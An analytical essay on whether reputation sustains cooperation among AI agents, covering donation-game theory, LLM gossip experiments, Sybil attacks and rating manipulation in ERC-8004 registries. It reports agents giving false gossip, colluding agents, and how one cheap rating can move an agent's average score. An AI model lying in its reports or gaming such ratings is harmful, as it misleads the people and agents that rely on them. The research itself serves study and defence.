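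The best sign of quality in *The Lobster Tank* comes from replies rather than karma. It ranked agents with PageRank, a method from Google's early search engine, which here favours agents that get replies from others who also get many replies. Stromfee, the busiest account with 51,174 comments, did not make the top eight, but eudaemon_0 did. A separate search for groups of agents that mostly talked to each other found one with 376 members, including almost all the agents whose writing the analysis had praised. This overlap is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if independent readers had rated members and non-members without knowing which were which.

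## When does reputation lead agents to cooperate?

Karma on Moltbook is a poor guide to an agent's quality, but agents might respond to a better record. Laboratory experiments can test this because researchers control what each agent learns about the others. Most of these experiments use a version of the donation game, a simple model of helping strangers. The game also shows how good a record must be before helping benefits the helper.

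### The donation game

In each round, two players meet, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up *c* points to give the recipient a larger benefit of *b* points. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and everyone helps, a player who has been donor once and recipient once gains 2 points overall. But a donor keeps a point by refusing, and a recipient who never meets that donor again cannot retaliate.

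Indirect reciprocity offers a way out, since A can help B because of how B treated others. Suppose donors help everyone except those they know to have refused, and let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. A player who always helps pays 1 as donor and gets 3 as recipient, for a total of 2. A player who always refuses pays nothing but gets help only from donors who don't know about the refusals, for an average of 3(1 − *q*). Helping pays when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to:

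*q* > *c*/*b*

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published this condition in 1998. In the example, helpers do better than refusers only if *q*, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, is more than a third. A refuser averages 1.5 points if *q* is 0.5, which is less than a helper gets, and 2.4 points if *q* is 0.2, which is more.

The condition assumes that players are donors as often as recipients, that everyone else already discriminates between helpers and refusers, and that donors help when they know nothing about the recipient. It also assumes that reputations are accurate, that players keep their identities, and that a point later is worth as much as a point now. It does not account for what happens to the reputation of a donor who refuses to help a cheat.

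### Four ways to judge a donor

That last omission matters because communities can judge such a refusal differently. Theorists have studied four rules in particular.

| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
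| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Suppose Ann, who has a good name, is the donor and meets Carl, a known cheat. Under image scoring, refusing saves her 1 point but gives her a bad name. The next time she is a recipient, the donor will know this with probability *q* and refuse her, so she loses 3*q* on average. If *q* is 0.5, she loses 1.5 points to save 1, so she would do better to help Carl.

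In general, punishing Carl loses Ann more than it saves whenever *q* > *c*/*b*, which is the same condition that makes helping worthwhile. A record good enough to deter cheating therefore also deters players from punishing cheats. Players who help everybody then do better than those who discriminate, and once these unconditional helpers are common, cheats can prosper.

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann can refuse to help Carl, a cheat, and keep her good reputation. Under shunning, she gets a bad reputation whether she helps him or not, so bad reputations spread to people whose only fault was to meet a cheat. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, note that theorists have identified eight types of rule that can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. All eight let a donor refuse to help a cheat without penalty.

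### How language models judge

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) measured which of these rules language models follow. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help someone, along with the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and asked whether the donor was good or bad.

Nearly all the models gave similar judgments of how recipients with good reputations were treated. When the recipient had a bad reputation, most judged helping to be good but differed on whether refusing was, which places them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models were mostly closer to simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

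Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 simple players who copied successful strategies, with *b* five times *c*. When everyone shared the same view of each player's reputation, average cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. But when players formed private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which is close to stern judging, fell from the highest among the models shown to almost none. Cooperation under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, was only moderate but fell much less.

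The table of rules suggests why. Suppose Ben thinks Carl is good and Dana thinks he is bad. If Ann refuses to help Carl, stern judging leads Ben to mark her as bad and Dana to mark her as good, so their disagreement about Carl becomes a disagreement about Ann. Under image scoring, they would agree about her because they both saw her refuse. Agents running on different models could easily disagree like this even if they read the same reports.

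Asking a model to promote cooperation may not help. When Pires and colleagues told models that their judgements could affect others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. This shift could help where opinions are private, but where reputations are shared it would replace simple standing with a rule that supports less cooperation.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), which extends the theory to groups, concludes that current language models tend to be too forgiving as judges and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. This fits the models' tendency to approve of helping cheaters.

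### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would give up some of their own payoff to help another agent, rather than only judge a story. Using a system called ALIGN, nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds of the donation game, in which a donor can give up *c* = 1 so that the recipient gains *b* = 5. Each pair met only once, and each agent was donor four times and recipient four times. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Donors could read all earlier messages.

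Zhu and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff, with a point in the next round worth a fraction *γ* of a point now. They show that in an endless game with a public record, cooperation can sustain itself if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here. They set *γ* to 0.99 in the main experiments.

In theory, self-interested players will never help if the game has a known last round. They gain nothing from a good reputation in the last round, so nobody helps then. A good reputation is therefore of no use in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

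| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model in the games described as endless. Those games actually stopped after 36 rounds, just like the finite ones, and only the description differed. Even so, some agents went from almost always helping to almost never helping when their instructions mentioned an end. Nobody announces a last round on an open network, but an operator who plans to shut an agent down tomorrow has a similar reason to stop caring about the agent's reputation.

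Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, the first four in the table, follow incentives, while chat models often cooperate too much. The evidence about chat models comes mainly from GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, since the other two never helped in games with a known end.

Tests with other values of *γ* also show large differences within each group. At 0.1, where theory predicts no helping, DeepSeek Reasoner never helped and GPT-4o Mini always did. But Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, helped in 52% of rounds. At 0.5, where cooperation can sustain itself, o4-mini helped in 97% of rounds and Llama 4 Maverick in 1%. Knowing the specific model therefore seems more useful than knowing its category.

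Gossip also increased cooperation for some models in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where buyers' messages served as reviews. With DeepSeek Reasoner, the share of high-quality products rose from 11% without gossip to 99% with it, and purchases of the more expensive customised version rose from 8% to 95%. With GPT-4o Mini, the share of high-quality products rose only from 0% to 13%. In a third setting, where agents decided how much money to entrust to each other, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

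### Why would anyone gossip honestly?

ALIGN's gossip was mostly informative, but some of it was false. A Gemini agent praised a donor who had just refused to help it, announcing "Jack cooperated this round!" A Qwen3 agent condemned a donor who had helped and advised others to withhold cooperation from him.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation, but in their proof a recipient's message has no effect on the recipient's own later payoff, so it has no incentive to either lie or tell the truth. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that every agent refusing to cooperate is another possible equilibrium, for example if all recipients send false messages.

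Ann's problem also arises in their proof. In the strategy it uses, donors refuse anyone ever reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. A donor who punishes a cheat by refusing to help would therefore be reported and lose all future help. If *γ* is above *c*/*b*, such a donor would do better to help the cheat, so the threat meant to deter cheating is not credible. The remedy is to ignore reports of refusing a known cheat, as simple standing and stern judging do.

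Written gossip can make this distinction because it can include why a donor refused, which may be one reason it worked better than a simple signal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told agents which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with written gossip. The experiment did not test whether the missing reasons caused the drop, but a score like karma omits them too.

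To test resistance to false gossip, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could check the gossip against their own experience, which is a good defence in a small group where every agent eventually meets the attackers. In a very large network, most agents would never have dealt with a given attacker.

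### RepuNet and its altruists

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues built RepuNet, a system in which agents could also choose their partners. They placed 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three settings: an investment game, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players decide at once whether to help. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner and its own standing in writing, decided whether to keep the partner, and could gossip to another agent.

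| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| With neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These cooperation rates show that gossip added very little. About 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving setting, so agents rarely learned about cheats from it. Agents could meet the same partners again and drop those who had treated them badly, so first-hand experience probably explains most of the cooperation. RepuNet is therefore better evidence that agents can choose good partners than that reputation makes strangers help each other.

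In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues described ten of the 20 agents as "altruistic and cooperative" and made the other ten self-interested. Without RepuNet, the cooperation rate fell to 9%, so the altruists could not sustain cooperation by themselves. But they may have helped the reputation system get started, because there were cooperative agents to find from the first round. ALIGN reached rates similar to RepuNet's with no altruists, so they are not always necessary.

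RepuNet also repeatedly prompts agents to think about their reputations, and this prompting alone might make them cooperate. The results for GPT-4o Mini are especially hard to interpret because in ALIGN it nearly always helped when there was gossip, even when refusing would have given it a higher payoff. Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% without it. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, but the repeat does not separate the effect of reputation information from that of the prompting.

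A better control would keep every prompt the same but give each agent another agent's reputation. If cooperation stayed high, agents would be reacting to the idea of reputation rather than to the information in the reputations.

ALIGN has a milder version of this problem. Zhu and colleagues say that the agents' objective of maximising their own payoff does not prescribe reputation tracking. But the full instructions tell recipients to review the log and judge whether the donor is trustworthy, and tell donors that all future agents will be able to see the recipient's message. The agents therefore did not have to discover that reputation might matter.

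### What changed after the first experiments

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the first such experiments in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents played 12 rounds of a donation game in which recipients received twice what donors gave up. Donors saw an accurate record of the recipient's latest donation and up to two earlier donations in the same chain. After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

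Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, only three of five runs succeeded. In those three, the average first-generation donation was at least 50% of the donor's resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that a group might need a certain level of initial generosity to cooperate, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

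ALIGN later replaced the accurate record with gossip that could be false, and included models better at working out the consequences of a bad reputation. Its results strongly suggest that models from more than one company can sustain cooperation through reputation.

Claude's donations may have risen because the survivors' strategies worked and so spread, or because Claude tended to make each strategy more generous when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and they could not rule out this bias.

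*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this, using arithmetic instead of donations. In the main conditions, the researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that had rewritten versions of a profitable agent's instructions. In a market that penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a neutral condition, where the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which instructions to copy, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this second rise could be due to chance, but it is about half the size of the first. A similar control in the donation game would show whether donations rise even when generosity gives a strategy no advantage.

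### Learning reputation without language

Language models are trained on text about reputation before they play any of these games. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small neural network without that background could learn to use reputation. The network chose how much to donate, from 0 to 1, and rated its donors on the same scale. It had no prior information about what a high or low rating meant.

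The learner built models of how the other players behaved and used them to work out how a small change in its own donation or rating would alter reputations, how those would alter others' donations, and how much it would receive in return. In the main test, one opponent never donated, while the other donated more when it and its partner both had good reputations. The learner reached 99% of the payoff in a full-cooperation benchmark. Standard learning methods settled on donating almost nothing.

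When each pair could meet only once per game, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still considered reputations when deciding how much to donate, but it began giving every donor the same rating. Praise had previously helped the learner partly by making the cooperative opponent more generous when they met again, which could no longer happen. This result suggests that repeated encounters may still matter for keeping ratings informative, even though indirect reciprocity lets strangers help each other without meeting twice.

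Pairs of agents in ALIGN also never met twice, yet their gossip was mostly informative. Training or instructions may have inclined those agents to report truthfully even though they gained nothing by it. If so, an operator could remove that inclination by telling an agent to lie.

The learner also had an important advantage, because its opponents already followed fixed rules for using reputations and it didn't have to create a system from scratch. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which learning agents could see reputation labels but developed cooperation only with an extra reward or with some players using fixed strategies.

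### Do agents form a reputation system or recall one?

Language-model agents could cooperate because they work out together how to treat helpers and cheats, or because their training text already describes how reputation works. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests for whether a group has formed a norm, meaning a shared pattern of conduct that its members maintain and that could have turned out differently:

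- Members come to behave more alike.
- The pattern disappears when members can no longer reward or punish each other, unless they had maintained it earlier and it has since become a habit.
- Separate groups in similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

The second test gives mixed results for ALIGN. Without gossip, the reasoning models stopped helping altogether, as expected if gossip was maintaining cooperation. But in a prisoner's dilemma version of the experiment, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it. Its cooperation without gossip probably came from training, because the group had hardly any other means of maintaining it.

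Removing gossip also changes the agents' instructions, so any effect could come from either change. Researchers could instead keep the messages but hide the recipient's name from the donor. The agents would still read about reputation but could not use it to reward or punish anyone.

None of these experiments settles the third test. DeepSeek Reasoner reached full cooperation in every run of the endless game with gossip, but this could mean that the incentives or its training allowed only one outcome. Vallinder and Hughes's Claude runs ended differently from one another, but a group that fails to cooperate has not necessarily adopted a different norm. It would be more useful to compare cooperative groups that judge the same act differently, such as a donor's refusal to help a cheat.

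A better experiment would make recall less useful. Researchers could disguise the donation game as an unfamiliar task and replace gossip with coloured marks that have no agreed meaning. If groups formed their own systems, red might come to mean "trustworthy" in one group and "cheat" in another. Researchers could then test this further by moving an agent to another group, where it should misread its new partners at first and gradually adapt.

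ALIGN's test with unexplained ones and zeros is the closest so far to a test of whether agents can invent a reputation system. Cooperation dropped sharply, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on meanings they already shared. On present evidence, language-model agents are better at applying a familiar reputation system to new incentives than at inventing one.

Recall may be good enough for an operator if every agent recalls the same rules. But Pires and colleagues found that models disagree most about how to treat cheats, where a shared rule matters most. ALIGN's main results and those of Vallinder and Hughes come from groups running on a single model, so they could not show disagreement between models.

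### From nine agents to an open network

Most agents on Moltbook leave quickly and rarely deal with each other twice. The lack of repeat encounters alone would not prevent cooperation. ALIGN's agents cooperated without any, but they could read every message about every possible partner. On an open network, reputation can support cooperation only if an agent's record lasts until its next encounter, reaches the agent deciding whether to help it, and is accurate.

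The condition from the donation game can include all three requirements. Suppose donors judge a recipient only by its latest reported action. Let *γ* be the probability that an agent is still active when it next needs help, *q* the probability that the donor checks its record, and *e* the probability that the record is wrong. A donor who checks will see a good record with probability 1 − *e* if the agent helped and *e* if it refused, so helping improves its chances by 1 − 2*e*. Helping then pays when:

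*γq*(1 − 2*e*) > *c*/*b*

If an agent has an 80% chance of staying, donors check half the time, and one record in five is wrong, the left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is below the one-third needed when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so refusing is more profitable even though no single figure is extreme. If forged gossip makes half the records wrong, the left side is zero and a good reputation has no value. An agent could also escape its record by returning under a new name, but none of these experiments allowed that.

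Cooperation could still survive where the recipient gains much more than the helper gives up. At 0.24, the gain must be at least 4.2 times the loss. Sharing the fix for a software bug could easily meet this condition, because the agent that found the fix has already done the work and can save another agent hours. Doing a long job for a stranger in the hope of later help often would not, since the job may take the helper nearly as much time as it saves the recipient.

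## What happens to reputation when new identities are almost free?

On an open network, an operator can bring an agent with a bad record back under a new name, or create a hundred identities and use them to praise one another. Both tricks are much older than AI agents, and by 2005 theorists had worked out a good deal about the damage they do. ERC-8004's public registries, where almost nothing prevents either trick, now show the effects.

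### Telling one participant from many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer on a network can verify that two strangers are different participants. The model assumes that participants know each other only through messages and that no trusted authority confirms their identities. Two strangers can then prove directly that they are different only by doing something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs to solve one.

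Even with this defence, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest participant that the network admits can pass as 50 participants. The tests must also happen simultaneously. If newcomers can join whenever they like, an attacker can solve the puzzle for one name and then use the same computer for the next, with no limit on the total.

Letting members vouch for newcomers does not stop an attacker from collecting false identities. Suppose anyone can join once ten members vouch for them. An attacker that gets ten false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer could show a different name to each group of ten members and collect 30 identities in a network of 300 honest members.

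Douceur concluded that a large network without a central authority cannot realistically prevent Sybil attacks. Prevention would require nearly equal resources among participants and tests coordinated across the whole network. Equal resources seem even less likely with AI agents, since their operators range from hobbyists with a laptop to companies with data centres.

Douceur also pointed out that many systems implicitly rely on an authority, for example by treating internet addresses as proof of identity. Moltbook similarly relies on X accounts, even though one person can open many of them.

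### Why newcomers get a bad deal

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a milder problem, in which each player has only one name at a time but can replace it for free. Players meet in random pairs and decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one does, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, they get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the players. Everyone can see the true history of every name, but no one can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

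Players with permanent names could sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who had just cheated. When new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so newcomers must fare worse than veterans to deter cheating. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though veterans sometimes defect against them.

Let *d* be the probability that the veteran defects. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, the smallest *d* that deters cheating follows from four steps:

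- A veteran who cheats another veteran gets 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1.
- A veteran who behaves well averages 1 + *αd* points per round, because a fraction *α* of partners are newcomers and exploiting one brings an extra point.
- A newcomer averages 1 − 2(1 − *α*)*d*, because an exploited newcomer loses 1 point instead of gaining 1.
- Starting again therefore costs *d*(2 − *α*) points, and the cheat is still there to pay with probability 1 − *α*.

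Cheating does not pay if:

(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*d* ≥ 1

If 10% of players leave each round (*α* = 0.1), *d* must be at least 0.585, so veterans must exploit newcomers in more than half of their meetings. Each such meeting earns the pair a total of 1 point instead of 2. Averaged over all players, the loss is *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Even if players punished newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected, newcomers would still be punished nearly all the time, because with so many players somebody defects by accident in almost every round.

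Their proof covers populations in which fewer than 30% leave per round. By the formula above, *d* would have to exceed 1 once *α* passed about 0.38, so even constant exploitation of newcomers would not deter cheats. This is a serious problem for a site like Moltbook, where most agents leave so soon that they might never bear the penalty for starting over. The model also optimistically assumes an accurate history, which false ratings would corrupt.

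An alternative is to charge for each new name, but the right fee depends on how much a player values money. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who value it only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If 10% of players leave each round, full cooperation is worth 10 points over an average stay, so a poor player would not pay a fee worth more than that. A wealthy player who cheats to gain 1 point has a 90% chance of still being present in the next round and having to pay for a new name, so deterring that player would take a fee of at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. No single fee both admits the poor player and deters the wealthy one, and the same problem arises when proof of work is required for entry.

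Friedman and Resnick prefer a solution in which an intermediary gives each person one permanent name per community. The intermediary can certify the name without seeing it by using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. The scheme restores full cooperation in their model, but it requires the kind of central authority that Douceur's network lacks.

### Which scores resist false identities?

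Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a network that cannot keep false identities out also cannot prevent them from improving symmetric scores. As Traupman explains, a score is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves it unchanged, which means it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom.

Symmetric reputation scores, such as average ratings and karma totals, fail if identities are free and false identities can rate each other however they like. An attacker can create a false copy of every participant and have the copies rate each other exactly as the originals did. The two halves of the network are then identical, so the copy of the best-rated participant must score as highly as the original.

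An asymmetric score can do better by starting from a participant you already trust, usually yourself. One version uses maximum flow, which treats reported work like water in pipes, so the narrowest pipe on a route limits how much gets through. Suppose an attacker does three hours of real work for you, and a false identity claims to have done 1,000 hours for the attacker. The route from you to the false identity runs through the attacker, so the false identity's score cannot exceed three.

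Maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standard, because no false identity can score higher than the attacker. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) argues that this standard is too weak. The attacker could create 100 false identities with a score of three each. If each identity received as many hours of help as its score, the attacker would get 300 hours of help for three hours of work. Stannat and colleagues therefore require that the ratio of the attacker's total gain to the honest work invested stay bounded, however many identities the attacker adds.

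Even this stricter standard lets an attacker gain something. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that no reputation system can be generalizable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant at once. It tries to limit what attackers gain instead of preventing attacks altogether.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 defines three public registries. In the identity registry, each agent has a numbered token held by a blockchain account (a wallet). The token can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services.

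The reputation registry accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

The standard is new, like most Ethereum standards written directly for AI or agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 such standards had reached final status.

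In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation, but the other two registries had a lot of activity.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
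| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 (7%) of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. An agent only had to list a service to be counted, so the number of working agents could be lower, although the study's abstract describes these services as live.

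Some empty registrations may be harmless, made by people reserving a name for later, although agents that did not link a file within a day of registering rarely did so afterwards. Bulk registration can also be harmless. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate wallets. But 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", and these seem less likely to represent distinct agents.

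On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file. It is hard to see what reviewers based these ratings on, unless they had found the agents some other way.

### Averaging unlike things

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an agent's average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest ratings must not be enough to move the average at will. Each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. They conclude that the reputation registry meets none of these conditions.

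The ratings cannot be compared because the standard lets reviewers record almost any number. Some give a score out of 100, while others enter 1 for "yes", a response time or an amount of revenue. An agent that scores 95 for quality and 1 ("yes") for being reachable would average 48, although both ratings are favourable.

Averaging only ratings with the same label does not always help. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. Ratings with some other labels don't distinguish between agents. On Base, all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" are 0, and all 957 labelled "miner-vouch" are 1.

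Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05. I would not read much into this, because nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate, and reviewers on the two chains tend to rate different qualities.

### How one rating moves an average

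Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the mean to *τ*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. After one more rating, *v*, the mean is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *τ* and solving for *v* gives:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

A single rating can move an agent's average to practically any value, because the registry accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If ten ratings average 80, one rating of 190 raises the mean to 90. A long honest record only makes the required rating larger. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

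A cap on ratings would prevent this, but the attacker could submit several top ratings instead. If the highest allowed rating is *v*max, then after *k* such ratings the mean is (*nm* + *kv*max)/(*n* + *k*). This reaches *τ* when *k*(*v*max − *τ*) is at least *n*(*τ* − *m*), so the attacker needs:

*k* = ⌈*n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v*max − *τ*)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With *n* = 10, *m* = 80, *τ* = 90 and *v*max = 100, *k* is 10, so the attacker has to submit as many ratings as the agent already had.

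Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each chain, the median agent needed one top rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Damaging a good agent's score is even easier. If the lowest allowed rating is 0, then by the same reasoning, lowering the mean from *m* to *τ* takes *n*(*m* − *τ*)/*τ* ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 90 would fall below 80 after two zeros, whereas raising an average from 80 to 90 took ten top ratings. A cap therefore gives agents with high scores limited protection from their rivals.

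Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings. To control a median, an attacker must supply about half of the ratings, which would be difficult in the case of the agent with 1,552 ratings. But rated agents on Ethereum average only two ratings each, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean.

### Ratings without evidence, at a quarter of a cent

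Reviewers can rate an agent without showing that they have ever used it. The file attached to a rating can cite a payment or a task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain cite neither.

Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web service within the request itself. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had paid anyone this way, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other ratings may still be real, since some agents may work for free or accept other kinds of payment, but a stranger reading the registry can't tell which ones are.

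Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, these are also the median costs of an attack. Even with ratings capped between 0 and 100, bringing the most-rated agent's average down to 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, or about 46 cents at Base's median fee.

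To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents with at least one such payment, the mean total was $16.74 and the median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating.

This ratio overstates what an attacker stands to gain, because it compares the fee with everything the agent had received, whereas a false rating earns the attacker only the extra business it brings. Seventy cents is also little incentive to cheat, and most registered agents probably received nothing. But the totals leave out payments that Xiong and colleagues could not trace, including those an intermediary held until the work was done, and one script could attack thousands of agents. At a quarter of a cent, the fee is unlikely to deter anyone who has a reason to cheat.

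### Who wrote the ratings?

The rule against rating one's own agent applies only to particular wallets, so an operator can get around it by opening another. The new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for reviewers whose funds came from the same source.

For each reviewer, they found the wallet that first funded it, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led back to the same wallet, even across different chains, and flagged them as Sybils. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated every agent's score.

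| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that kept some ratings | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings look like promotion. They raised scores most for agents that listed a service, by a median of 15.9 points. In one group, nine reviewers with a common funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of these ratings were scores of 100.

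The flagged ratings on BNB Smart Chain are more puzzling, because they usually lowered scores. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of them were exactly 70. Somebody promoting their own agents would presumably give more than 70. The group may have been an automated rating service, or a project trying to make the registry look busy.

In the most blatant case, on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Seventy-nine of the wallets never made another transaction. The operator sent the money through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The shared-funder test excludes smart contracts as funders, so it could easily miss a group like this.

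### How the test could flag honest reviewers

The test can also flag people with no connection to each other. Many people buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet. An exchange may send thousands of customers their withdrawals from the same wallet, which would make it the first funder for all of them. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts but do not describe excluding exchanges, whose payment wallets are often ordinary accounts. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes accidental matches more likely, since two strangers match if their money came from the same exchange at any step.

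Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same problem. If a platform gave each new user a few cents for fees, all its users would appear to be a single operator.

The ratings that cite payments give some reason to take this possibility seriously. The test flagged 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that cited a payment. Xiong and colleagues matched 669 of the 770 to actual transactions, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. The reviewers could have copied references to other people's payments, or an operator could have paid its own agent, but some reviewers may have been honest customers. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same marketplace, so its customers might also have received their first funds from a common source.

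Running the test on random Base wallets that have never used ERC-8004 would be a simple check. Flagging 90.6% of reviewers would be strong evidence of coordination if only 10% of those wallets also shared a funder with many others, but would mean little if 80% did.

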